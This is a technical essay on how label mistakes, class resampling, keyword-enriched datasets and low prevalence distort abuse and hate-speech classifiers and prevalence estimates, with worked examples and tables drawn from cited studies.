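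Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive, and the final labels correctly mark 80% of the abusive posts but wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones. The 2% rate is plausible given Yue's finding that, among comments without the word "you", a single rater flagged 6% of those that most of the other raters considered non-toxic. If four raters made such errors independently, 2.0% of harmless comments would get at least two wrong flags.

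| | Labelled abusive | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 278 posts labelled abusive (29%) are actually abusive, mainly because abuse is rare. If 7.6% of the posts were abusive, which is the share of toxic comments in Yue's data, 77% of the abusive labels would be correct at the same error rates.

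Copying the posts labelled abusive until there are 9,722 of them makes them half the training set. Because 71% of them are harmless posts with the wrong label, the copying alone raises the share of wrong labels in the training data from 2.2% to 36%.

The effect on scores follows from the odds multiplier. The training ratio before copying is 9,722 ÷ 278, or about 35, so balancing multiplies the odds of an abusive label by 35. If mistakes are random, a plainly harmless post has a 2% chance of that label, and a model that learns the balanced data perfectly gives it these odds and this score:

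odds = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 35 ≈ 0.71

score = 0.71 ÷ (1 + 0.71) ≈ 0.42

Without resampling, the post would score 0.02. A plainly abusive post, with an 80% chance of the abusive label, goes from 0.80 to 0.99.

Random mistakes don't change which posts an ideal balanced model flags. A post with a true chance q of being abusive has a chance of 0.02 + 0.78q of receiving the abusive label. The balanced model scores the post above 0.5 if this chance exceeds the average for all posts, 0.0278, which happens when q is above 1%, the same cut-off that perfect labels would give. But the model will also flag any kind of harmless post that annotators mislabel more than 2.8% of the time, which is only slightly above the 2% rate assumed here.

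### When the mistakes cluster

Annotators mislabel some kinds of post far more often than others. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) notes that both people and neural networks make more errors on harder examples, a pattern that simple random noise doesn't reproduce. Dialect is one source of difficulty. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) explains that speakers of African American English often use a word that is a slur elsewhere to mean "guys". An annotator who doesn't know this may label a friendly tweet abusive. Irony causes similar errors when annotators see a post without the surrounding conversation.

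Suppose the same 198 mistakes are concentrated on 500 harmless posts that contain slurs, dialect or irony.

| Harmless posts | Number | Wrongly labelled abusive | Score, no resampling | Score after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes: all posts | 9,900 | 198 (2%) | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Clustered mistakes: slurs, dialect or irony | 500 | 150 (30%) | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Clustered mistakes: other posts | 9,400 | 48 (0.5%) | 0.005 | 0.15 |

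The balanced model flags all 500 difficult posts, including the 350 that annotators labelled correctly. Without resampling, the model would flag none of them at a threshold of 0.5.

Milder clustering is enough to cause false alarms. In Yue's data, a single rater flagged 10% of the non-toxic comments that contained four or more second-person words such as "you". With four independent raters, 5.2% of such comments would get the wrong label. Multiplying the odds of a wrong label by 35 gives these comments a score of 0.66.

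A test set labelled by the same annotators will not reveal the problem. The next table compares two classifiers on the 10,000 posts with clustered mistakes, scored first against the annotators' labels and then against the correct labels.

| Classifier | Posts flagged | Flagged posts labelled abusive | F1 by the labels | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only the 100 abusive posts | 100 | 80 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
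| Also flags the 500 difficult harmless posts | 600 | 230 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The perfect classifier gets the lower measured score, so a developer who tunes the training ratio on these labels would tend to pick a ratio that produces the second classifier.

### How copying, SMOTE and random deletion treat a mistake

In the example, balancing by copying makes each post labelled abusive appear about 35 times, so the 198 mislabelled posts fill more than 6,900 rows. A large network can memorise a post that it sees this often, along with its wrong label. Copying is particularly hazardous when duplicate posts have conflicting labels, which *Combined Cleaning and Resampling Algorithm for Multi-Class Imbalanced Data with Label Noise* (2020) calls contradictory learning instances. If annotators labelled one copy of a retweeted joke abusive and another harmless, the original data correspond to a score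 of 0.5 for abuse. After balancing, the abusive version appears 35 times and the harmless one once, which corresponds to a score of 0.97.

SMOTE creates synthetic points by interpolating between two posts labelled abusive, so one wrong label can affect many new points. *When Noisy Labels Meet Class Imbalance on Graphs* (2025) describes the same effect in graph data, where wrong labels in the rare class produce erroneous synthetic examples. If only 29% of the posts labelled abusive are abusive and SMOTE pairs them at random, 8% of the synthetic points come from two abusive posts, 41% from one, and about half from none. The share that comes from two abusive posts would probably be higher in practice, because SMOTE pairs neighbouring posts and abusive posts tend to have abusive neighbours.

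ADASYN could do worse, because it creates the most points around examples whose neighbours belong to the other class. A harmless post mislabelled as abusive will often have all five of its nearest neighbours labelled harmless, so it receives the largest possible share of new points. Reviewers can reread a copied post and correct its label, but they can't check a synthetic point this way because it is a vector with no text.

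**Random undersampling.** Deleting posts at random leaves the error rate in each class unchanged. After balancing the example, 71% of the 278 posts labelled abusive are still harmless, and a plainly harmless post still scores 0.42. The deletion also discards almost all the abuse that annotators missed, leaving on average fewer than one of the 20 abusive posts labelled harmless. Correcting those 20 labels would have raised the number of real abusive examples from 80 to 100.

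### Cleaning methods delete mistakes and hard negatives together

Some undersampling methods delete posts whose labels seem out of place. Tomek link removal finds pairs of posts that have different labels and are each other's nearest neighbours, and usually deletes the one from the majority class. The edited nearest neighbours method checks a post's nearest neighbours, typically three, and deletes the post if most of them have a different label. The instance hardness threshold method trains a classifier to estimate how likely each post's label is, then deletes the majority-class posts whose labels seem least likely.

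Undersampling methods such as edited nearest neighbours can remove mislabelled posts. A threat labelled harmless will often have neighbours labelled as threats, so edited nearest neighbours would delete it. However, a correctly labelled post that quotes a threat to report it may have the same neighbours. The method can't distinguish the two posts, and deleting both leaves fewer hard negatives for training the classifier.

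In the example with clustered mistakes, using the instance hardness threshold to balance the classes would keep only the 278 blandest posts labelled harmless. It would remove all 20 abusive posts that annotators had missed, but also the 350 difficult harmless posts they had labelled correctly. The other 150 difficult harmless posts would remain, because they were labelled abusive and the method doesn't remove posts from the smallest class. Every remaining harmless post with a slur, dialect or irony would therefore be labelled abusive. Random undersampling would keep about 10 of the 350 as counterexamples.

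Such cleaning can also distort test scores, as *Study of Undersampling Method* (Verdikha, Adji and Permanasari, 2018) shows. The study applied the instance hardness threshold to Waseem and Hovy's English tweets, using four kinds of classifier to measure which tweets were hard to classify. After preprocessing, the dataset had 1,923 racist tweets, 3,119 sexist ones and 10,701 others. With logistic regression as the classifier, the classes ended up equal in size, which implies that the method deleted about 8,800 of the other tweets and 1,200 sexist ones. The deleted sexist tweets were the ones the classifier rated least typical, so the method removed abuse as well as harmless posts.

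The researchers then ran ten-fold cross-validation on the remaining tweets. The table shows sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of tweets outside a class that the classifier keeps out of it.

| Classifier tested | Sensitivity, all tweets | Sensitivity, cleaned | Specificity, all tweets | Specificity, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
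| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Both measures rose for every classifier, which changing the threshold could not achieve. This is probably because the researchers cleaned the data before dividing them into folds, so the test folds no longer contained the tweets that the judge had got wrong. A platform can't remove difficult posts before classifying them. The researchers also didn't check how many of the deleted tweets had wrong labels, so it's unclear whether the method removed mainly mistakes or hard negatives.

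The best evidence for cleaning comes from tabular data. Intharah and colleagues note that two of the ten best-ranked oversamplers in Kovács's 2019 benchmark, SMOTE-IPF and SMOTE with Tomek links, remove examples after creating synthetic ones. But for each learning algorithm tested, even the best oversampler beat plain SMOTE by less than 0.01 in average ROC-AUC.

### What audits of abuse labels found

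Researchers usually find doubtful labels while studying a classifier's errors. Van Aken and colleagues read 200 false negatives and 200 false positives for the toxic label in the Jigsaw data. They doubted the labels of 23% of the false negatives, often because the comment quoted someone else's abuse or the writer was criticising themselves. They judged 53% of the false positives to be toxic after all. If the samples are representative, doubtful labels account for about 1,250 of the classifier's 3,375 errors, or 37%.

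Later audits found comparable shares of wrong labels in other data. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues had two researchers check every test post in HateXplain that their model got wrong. HateXplain contains about 20,000 posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) examined comments by software developers. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) checked labels for the toxic words within a post, and *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) checked those for offensive tweets.

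| Data | Errors checked | Share with doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | False negatives | 23% |
| Jigsaw comments | False positives | 53% |
| Davidson tweets, hate speech | False negatives | 9% |
| Davidson tweets, hate speech | False positives | 10% |
| HateXplain posts | All 597 errors | 56% |
| GitHub comments | 100 false positives, 6 false negatives | 43% |
| HateXplain, toxic words | Sample of errors | 41% |
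| SemEval, toxic words | Sample of errors | 24% |
| SemEval offensive tweets | False positives | 6% |

These percentages are the share of a model's apparent errors that were label mistakes, not the share of all labels that are wrong. In the worked example, a perfect classifier would disagree with the annotators on 218 posts, and every disagreement would be a label mistake, even though 97.8% of the labels are right. The auditors also knew that a model had disagreed with each label, which may have made them more likely to doubt it. An audit of errors also can't find label mistakes that the model has learned to repeat.

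The Jigsaw audit found more toxic comments labelled non-toxic than non-toxic comments labelled toxic. Applying its percentages to all the errors gives an estimate of about 840 and 410 respectively. A developer who undersamples by randomly deleting comments from the majority non-toxic class would throw away most of the 840 mislabelled toxic comments without noticing them.

Estimates of label error are also high when posts are chosen because annotators disagreed about them. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) relabelled 76 HateXplain posts on which the original annotators had not been unanimous. They read other posts by the same users, applied the United Nations definition of hate speech, and changed 37 of the labels (49%). But before the three new annotators settled their differences by discussion,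 their Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a scale similar to kappa's, was only 0.52. Some of the 37 new labels are therefore contestable too.

### Experiments on noise and imbalance

Two experiments support the idea that wrong labels do more harm when the classes are uneven. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) created datasets of the same size with different class ratios, then trained models on clean and noisy labels. Noise reduced PR-AUC more as the imbalance increased.

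Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, corrupted 1% to 20% of the training labels in 148,000 Jigsaw comments and trained a small convolutional network. They also tested their own method, which gives zero weight to the comments with the highest loss. The second column below shows how many positive labels would still be right, assuming random corruption and the 3% share of positive comments that they report.

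| Labels corrupted | Positive labels still correct (calculated) | PR-AUC, ordinary training | PR-AUC, highest-loss comments dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 0.586 | 0.671 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.397 | 0.434 |
| 10% | 22% | 0.255 | 0.282 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.172 | 0.186 |

Raising the share of corrupted labels from 1% to 5% lowered PR-AUC by nearly a third. The calculated column is uncertain because about 10% of Jigsaw comments have at least one label, while the average for the six labels taken separately is closer to 3%.

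The noise in this experiment was random, so the results probably understate the problem of clustered mistakes. Neither experiment compared resampled with unresampled training data, so the claim that resampling makes label noise worse in abuse classifiers is based on the arithmetic above, not direct measurement.

### Correcting labels before resampling

The cheapest remedy is to reread the posts labelled abusive first. In the example, checking those 278 posts would remove all 198 wrong abuse labels, while checking the majority class would mean reading 9,722 posts. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000, or 52 cents per tweet, to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets. At that price, relabelling the 278 posts would cost about $145. The abusive class would shrink to 80 posts, and the ratio of non-abusive to abusive posts would rise from 35 to 124, but oversampling would then copy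 only real abuse.

This step doesn't find the 20 abusive posts labelled harmless. A developer can look for them by training a model on the original data and rereading the harmless posts that it scores highest. Random undersampling should come only after this search.

A second round of labelling needs a better procedure than the first, or it will repeat the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues split the judgement into smaller questions, checked each annotator's answers for consistency, and asked annotators to mark the words that justified their decision. These measures suit contested posts because they test whether each annotator applied the policy consistently, without requiring everyone to agree.

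Using a language model as the second annotator can introduce new mistakes that cluster in certain kinds of comments. In Yue's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of non-toxic comments with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. All seven language models tested flagged comments containing "you" too readily. A developer who relabelled a rare class with such a model and then duplicated the relabelled comments would multiply these errors.

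**Confident learning** uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that may be wrong. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) divides it into estimation, pruning and retraining. In the version from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019), models first score posts they did not train on. The method then averages the abuse scores of all posts labelled abusive, and a post labelled harmless that scores above this average is a suspected mistake. Likewise, a post labelled abusive is suspect if its predicted probability of being harmless is above the average for posts labelled harmless.

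When mistakes are random, the method finds all 218 wrong labels in the example. Ideal scores are 0.80 for abusive posts and 0.02 for harmless ones, and the average for posts labelled abusive is 0.24. When mistakes are clustered, the difficult harmless posts score 0.30, and the average rises to 0.39. Their probability of being harmless, 0.70, is also below the average of 0.98 for posts labelled harmless. The method therefore leaves all 150 of these mistakes in place and finds only the other 68. Of the posts still labelled abusive, 35% would be abusive, up from 29%. Northcutt and Jiang assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, which is not the case for clustered mistakes.

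Confident learning can also delete rare kinds of real abuse. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) describes a related method, rank pruning, which estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and removes that many of the least plausible posts. In the example, it would remove the 198 lowest-scoring posts labelled abusive. Suppose 20 of the 80 real abusive posts are implicit and score below 20 of the harmless ones. The method would then keep 60 abusive posts and 20 harmless ones. The labels would be much cleaner, with 75% correct, but oversampling would have no implicit abuse left to copy.

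This risk is greater with imbalanced data. According to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), models learn the majority class first, so examples from the rare class keep a high loss for longer. Methods for noisy labels treat high-loss examples as suspect, while methods for imbalance often give them more weight. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) reduces a different weakness by running confident learning separately for each social group, and reports that this finds wrong hate speech labels better than the standard version.

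Sending suspected mistakes to human annotators is safer than deleting them. The search for wrong labels also has to come before any copying. If a mislabelled post has 34 copies in the other folds, the model that scores it has trained on its wrong label, so the label will look well supported.

**Keeping the votes.** Where several people rated each post, their votes can be used to find the labels worth rechecking. If each of four raters independently catches 58% of abuse and wrongly flags 6% of harmless posts, then labelling a post abusive when at least two of them flag it catches about 80% of abuse and wrongly labels about 2% of harmless posts, the rates used in the example.

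| Abusive votes out of four | Abusive posts | Harmless posts | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 0 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 33 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 36 | 189 | 16% |
| 1 | 17 | 1,973 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 3 | 7,729 | 0.04% |

Almost all the posts wrongly labeled abusive had tied votes. Requiring three votes for an abusive label would raise the share of those labels that are correct from 29% to 84%, but it would also miss 36 of the 80 abusive posts. Rereading the 225 tied posts would remove nearly all the mistakes without missing those 36.

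A developer can also train on the votes directly. If s is the share of raters who called a post abusive and p is the model's score, the loss for that post is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals s. The target for a tied post is then 0.5 instead of 1, so a doubtful post no longer counts as much as a unanimous one. The score estimates how many raters would object to a post, which is useful if a platform wants to treat contested posts differently.

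Full balancing would undo much of this advantage. In the example, 6% of raters on average call a plainly harmless post abusive, and harmless votes outnumber abusive ones by about 14 to 1. Giving both kinds of vote equal total weight would raise the post's score from 0.06 to 0.48. It makes more sense to train on vote shares in their original proportions and choose a threshold afterwards. Vote shares also can't correct an error that most raters share. If three of four raters misread a harmless post in dialect as abusive, the target is 0.75, and only raters who know the dialect can correct it.

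## Training ratios that differ from the share of abuse on a platform

A correctly labeled dataset can still misrepresent a platform, because researchers rarely collect abusive posts at random. They look where they expect to find abuse, so the dataset contains a larger share of it than the platform does, even before any oversampling or undersampling. Like resampling, this changes the ratio between the classes, but it also changes the kinds of posts in each class.

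### How researchers enrich datasets

Most hate speech datasets begin with a keyword search. According to Rahman and colleagues, researchers usually retrieve tweets that contain a term from a list of "hate words" and give annotators a random sample of the matches. Other teams collect posts from places where abuse is common. Madukwe and colleagues list one dataset from Reddit communities known to be toxic and another from Facebook pages such as that of an anti-Islamic organisation in Belgium.

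Some researchers choose the users instead. De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech*, chose 367 Twitter profiles by their names, pictures and language, and collected 49,311 of their tweets. For the harmless class, they took 35,166 tweets from 66 users, such as reporters and imams, who wrote about Islam, Iraq or Syria without hatred, and added 15,000 random tweets.

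In *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), annotators labeled 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users and found that only 49 were hateful.

| Posts | How researchers found them | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Gab posts | Search similar to the Reddit one | 43% |
| Nigerian tweets, enriched sample | Words for hate and for targeted groups | 33% |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | Keyword search | 31% |
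| Reddit comments | Hate keywords in toxic communities | 24% |
| Tweets about refugees and Muslims | Topical words and hashtags | 17% |
| Davidson tweets | Lexicon of hateful terms | 6% |
| Nigerian tweets, random sample | Random draw | 0.16% |

### Why no formula undoes enrichment

A developer can correct the scores after random resampling because each class keeps its original mix of posts. Enrichment, by contrast, selects posts by their text. Let s(x) be the chance that a collection method picks a post with text x. The frequency of that text among the collected abusive posts is then

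P(x | abusive, collected) = s(x) × P(x | abusive) ÷ S

where S is the average of s(x) over all abusive posts. Under random resampling, s(x) is the same for every abusive post, so it equals S and the two cancel. Under keyword search, s(x) is zero for posts without a keyword. Giving each post a weight of 1/s(x) would restore the original mix if every post had some chance of selection, but no weight can bring back posts that the search never returns.

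The posts that a keyword search misses can be most of the abuse. In the random sample by Tonneau and colleagues, 93.8% of the hateful tweets contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5% in their keyword sample.

Applying the ratio correction to data collected by keyword search can make the scores worse. Because a keyword search selects tweets by wording alone, a tweet with given wording is as likely to be hateful in the dataset as on the platform. If half the tweets with a certain phrase are hateful, a model that learned the dataset perfectly would correctly score them 0.50. Correcting for the difference between the share of hate in the dataset (33%) and on the platform (0.16%) would lower that score to 0.003.

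Collecting tweets from chosen users distorts how strongly particular words are associated with a label. In the data collected by De Smedt and colleagues, a tweet containing "lion" has an 81% chance of being jihadist hate speech, because the jihadist users call brave fighters lions. Most people who tweet about lions mean the animal or a sports team.

Classifiers do worse on the abuse that keyword searches miss. Rahman and colleagues avoided keyword search by running several existing classifiers on random tweets and labelling a sample of those that at least one classifier scored highly. A BERT model trained on the labelled tweets had an F1 of 0.48 for hateful tweets that contained known hate words and 0.27 for those that didn't. The second figure is imprecise because the test set had only 15 hateful tweets without such words, of which the model found 4.

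Tonneau and colleagues tested the effect of the mix of posts separately from the ratio. They built a second training sample by active learning, in which annotators repeatedly labelled tweets that a model had flagged as hateful. In this sample, 72.5% of the hateful tweets contained no search term. The researchers then cut the two samples to the same size and class shares. Models trained on the active learning sample, which was more varied, consistently ranked random tweets better, so the gain could not have come from a difference in class ratio.

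### Precision as a function of prevalence

Let π be the prevalence of abuse, R a classifier's recall and F its false positive rate. Abusive posts that the classifier flags make up a share πR of all posts, and harmless posts that it flags make up a share (1 − π)F. Therefore

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

When abuse is rare, precision depends mainly on how F compares with π.

De Smedt and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on 45,000 hateful tweets and 45,000 safe ones, using three-fold cross-validation. They report a precision and recall of 82%, averaged over the two classes. Across the three tests, the classifier caught 37,748 of the hateful tweets and flagged 8,708 of the safe ones, so R is 0.839 and F is 0.194. The table shows what its precision would be at other prevalences and with a lower F.

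| False positive rate | Half of posts hateful | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4% (measured) | 81% | 33% | 4.2% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 46% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 89% | 46% |

With one hateful tweet per thousand harmless ones, the classifier would wrongly flag about 230 harmless tweets for each hateful tweet it caught. De Smedt and colleagues themselves warn that the task would be much harder in practice, with thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one.

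The recall seems to carry over to new authors. On about 17,000 pro-ISIS tweets, nearly all by other people, the classifier flagged 76%, and the researchers judged another 10% to be neutral reporting that it was right not to flag. That implies a recall of about 84% on the rest. It is less clear that the false positive rate carries over, because about 70% of the safe tweets they collected came from users who write about the same subjects as the jihadists. The rate might well be lower on Twitter as a whole, but it would have to fall from 19.4% to 0.08% for half of the flags to be correct, and the classifier also flagged 60 of 450 Wikipedia articles.

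The share of abuse in the test data also affects whether balancing the training data looks worthwhile. In *Beyond Toxic*, Korotkova and Chung (2023) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three combined toxicity datasets. In one version of the training, they drew toxic and harmless texts with equal probability. The table shows four of their test sets, including video captions from a customer of a company's moderation service.

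| Test set | Share positive | F1, no balancing | F1, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, social media comments | 50% | 0.751 | 0.800 |
| SOLID, tweets | 28% | 0.879 | 0.879 |
| Customer's video captions | 17% | 0.162 | 0.198 |
| Jigsaw comments | 10% | 0.690 | 0.652 |

Balancing raised F1 on the test set that was half toxic and lowered it on the Jigsaw comments, as one would expect if it mainly made the model flag more texts. Both models did badly on the captions, which look like an exception to this pattern. The customer's categories include crime and drugs, which toxicity datasets hardly cover. Flagging every caption would give an F1 of 0.30. When Korotkova and Chung kept the harmless captions but counted only hate speech and obscenity as positive, balancing lowered F1 from 0.273 to 0.240.

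### Testing classifiers on random tweets

The best evidence on public classifiers comes from *HateDay*, the collection of 240,000 random tweets from a single day. Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, compared with the 0.29% found under Twitter's own policy. The figure is probably higher because *HateDay* also counts attacks on political groups, which make up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German.

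The researchers ran public hate speech models on these tweets and on existing academic datasets. Across all models, languages and countries, average precision (also called PR-AUC) was 40% on the academic datasets, 9.4% on the random tweets and 87.2% on HateCheck's short test cases. The next table gives the best model on random tweets for six of the twelve samples.

| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic data | Average precision, random tweets |
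|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |

Part of the drop occurs because average precision falls with prevalence, even if a model ranks posts equally well. Random scores would give an average precision equal to the prevalence. The best model's average precision is about 25 times that level in India, the United States and the English sample, so much of the apparent advantage on Indian tweets comes from hate being more common there.

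The kinds of posts in a dataset also matter. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but attacked no group. Models also gave high scores to neutral tweets that quoted hate speech. Political hate was more common in most of the random samples than in academic datasets, and the models often missed it. Models performed better where the target groups in the academic datasets more closely matched those of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but performance did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled examples. With only twelve samples, other differences between languages could explain some of this.

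The Nigerian study by the same research group shows how an enriched test set can hide differences between models. Ten models each selected the tweets they scored as most hateful, and half of the selected tweets were hateful. The table compares average precision on these tweets and on the random sample.

| Model | Highest-scoring tweets, 50% hateful | Random tweets, 0.16% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, pretrained on Nigerian tweets | 89.3% | 33.7% |
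| DeBERTaV3 | 85.3% | 29.7% |
| HateBERT | 78.6% | 7.6% |
| Perspective | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 60.3% | 3.1% |

DeBERTaV3 scores 7 points higher than HateBERT on the first set and almost four times as high on random tweets. A model trained on American posts had an average precision of 0.6% on random tweets, partly because a Hausa phrase for "how are you" contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur.

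**Why the formula can underestimate precision.** The formula uses the platform's false positive rate, which an enriched test set may greatly overstate. NaijaXLM-T had an average precision of 83.4% on held-out tweets from the enriched training data, about 28% of them hateful. A precision and recall of 0.80 each would be typical for that average precision, and would mean that the model flagged 7.8% of the harmless tweets. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the formula then predicts a precision of 1.6%. Yet the model's best F1 on the random sample was 0.395, which requires a precision of at least about 25%. Most random tweets are about everyday matters and are much easier to recognise as harmless than those found by searching for hate. A platform therefore has to measure the false positive rate on a random sample of its own posts.

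Tonneau and colleagues conclude that classifiers this inaccurate should send posts to moderators instead of removing them. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, of which roughly 1,470 would be hateful. Reviewing the 9,200 tweets (1%) that the classifier scores highest would catch 60% of the hateful ones, or about one for every ten tweets reviewed. Reviewing 10% would catch 76%, but each additional hateful tweet found would take about 350 more reviews. The sample has only 49 hateful tweets, so the increase from 60% to 76% is only about eight tweets.

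The wider study found similar review workloads. In most of the *HateDay* samples, reviewing 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate, and reviewing 10% would catch 70% to 90%. Reviewing 10% of English tweets would mean checking 5.1 million a day, which would take about 42,500 hours at 30 seconds each. The researchers had only public models and the tweets' text, whereas platforms can also use private models, user reports and account histories.

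A language model that classifies posts from written instructions alone has no training ratio for abuse, but its precision depends on prevalence just as a trained classifier's does. On English tweets in *HateDay*, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B had an average precision of 4.6% and 3.5%, compared with 10.1% for Perspective. These models and GPT-3.5 are two to four years old and far weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what a language model could do today.

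### Estimating how common abuse is with a resampled classifier

Counting the posts that a classifier flags is the simplest way to estimate what share of posts is abusive, but the estimate is badly wrong if the classifier was trained on resampled data. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, 1% of them abusive, the model trained on balanced classes has a recall of 0.894 and a false positive rate of 0.106, so it flags 11% of posts. The model trained without resampling flags only 0.4%, because it misses most of the abuse.

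If R and F are known, the count can be adjusted. The flagged share q equals πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

π = (q − F) ÷ (R − F)

For the balanced model, this is (0.1135 − 0.1057) ÷ (0.894 − 0.1057), or 1.0%, which is correct. But the estimate relies on a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the developer underestimated F by one percentage point, the result would be 2.2%, and overestimating it by one point would give a negative prevalence.

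Measuring F precisely enough takes so many labels that the classifier may no longer be useful for estimating the share of abuse. Suppose annotators label 10,000 random posts. Using these labels to estimate R and F for the balanced model, then adjusting the model's count over all the platform's posts, gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Simply counting the abusive posts among the 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.1 points. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, likewise advise that a ready-made classifier is of limited use for a single estimate. It can help choose which posts to label, but it is mainly useful for repeated estimates over time, because it can score new posts that nobody has labeled.

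Their method has two stages. In the calibration stage, people label a sample of posts from a starting period, and the researchers fit a calibration curve to it, which also corrects scores inflated by resampling. The extrapolation stage applies the classifier to later posts, and for this the researchers must assume that something has stayed the same:

- **Stable class-conditional densities.** Abusive posts get the same spread of scores as before, and so do harmless posts, but their proportions may change. The adjusted count relies on this assumption when it reuses R and F.
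- **A stable calibration curve.** A post with a given score is as likely to be abusive as before, but high or low scores may become more common.

Wu and Resnick simulated data that fit each assumption, and applied both methods to all of them.

| What stays the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
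| Densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 percentage points and the weak one by 36 to 65. A resampled model that ranks posts well is therefore still usable after calibration, but one that ranks them poorly is risky.

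They then estimated toxicity in comments on news stories, using Perspective's scores and 3,460 comments from August 2021 that crowd workers had labelled. Their estimates of the toxic share over 2022 averaged 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Treating Perspective's raw scores as probabilities gave far higher figures for all three platforms. Late in the year, the choice of assumption also determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic.

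Perspective's scores dropped suddenly after a change in May 2022, and so did the estimates based on raw scores or stable densities. The researchers fitted a new calibration curve for the changed version, and estimates using that curve stayed about the same. Toxicity is unlikely to have fallen on three platforms in the same week, so this result favours the calibration curve for this kind of data. The researchers also suggest comparing two independent classifiers, since an assumption is more plausible if both give similar estimates under it.

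### How platforms measure prevalence

Large platforms avoid much of this difficulty by labelling random samples. They usually count views instead of posts, so a hateful post counts for more when more people see it. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) describes how reviewers in different languages and regions label a sample of the content that people saw. Using this method, Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views from July to September 2020. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identifies only three platforms that published prevalence figures as of 2023: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

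Random samples contain very few violations, so some platforms sample risky posts more heavily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to its views multiplied by a classifier's risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every post can be drawn. Each sampled post then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. If C is the number of views, Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance of selection, the estimated prevalence is

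Σ (C × Y ÷ p) ÷ Σ (C ÷ p)

with both sums running over the sampled posts. This is the weighting by 1/s(x) that keyword-based datasets don't allow.

Suppose a platform has a million equally viewed posts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and a classifier puts 900 of those in a high-risk group of 10,000 posts. A random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 10 abusive ones. A sample of 5,000 from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the rest would contain about 450. Each sampled post from the high-risk group would stand for 2 posts, and each of the others for 198. The standard error of the estimated number of abusive posts would fall from about 316 to 146. But if the classifier put only 600 of the abusive posts in the high-risk group, the standard error would be about 283, hardly better than random sampling, because most of the uncertainty comes from the abuse the classifier misses.

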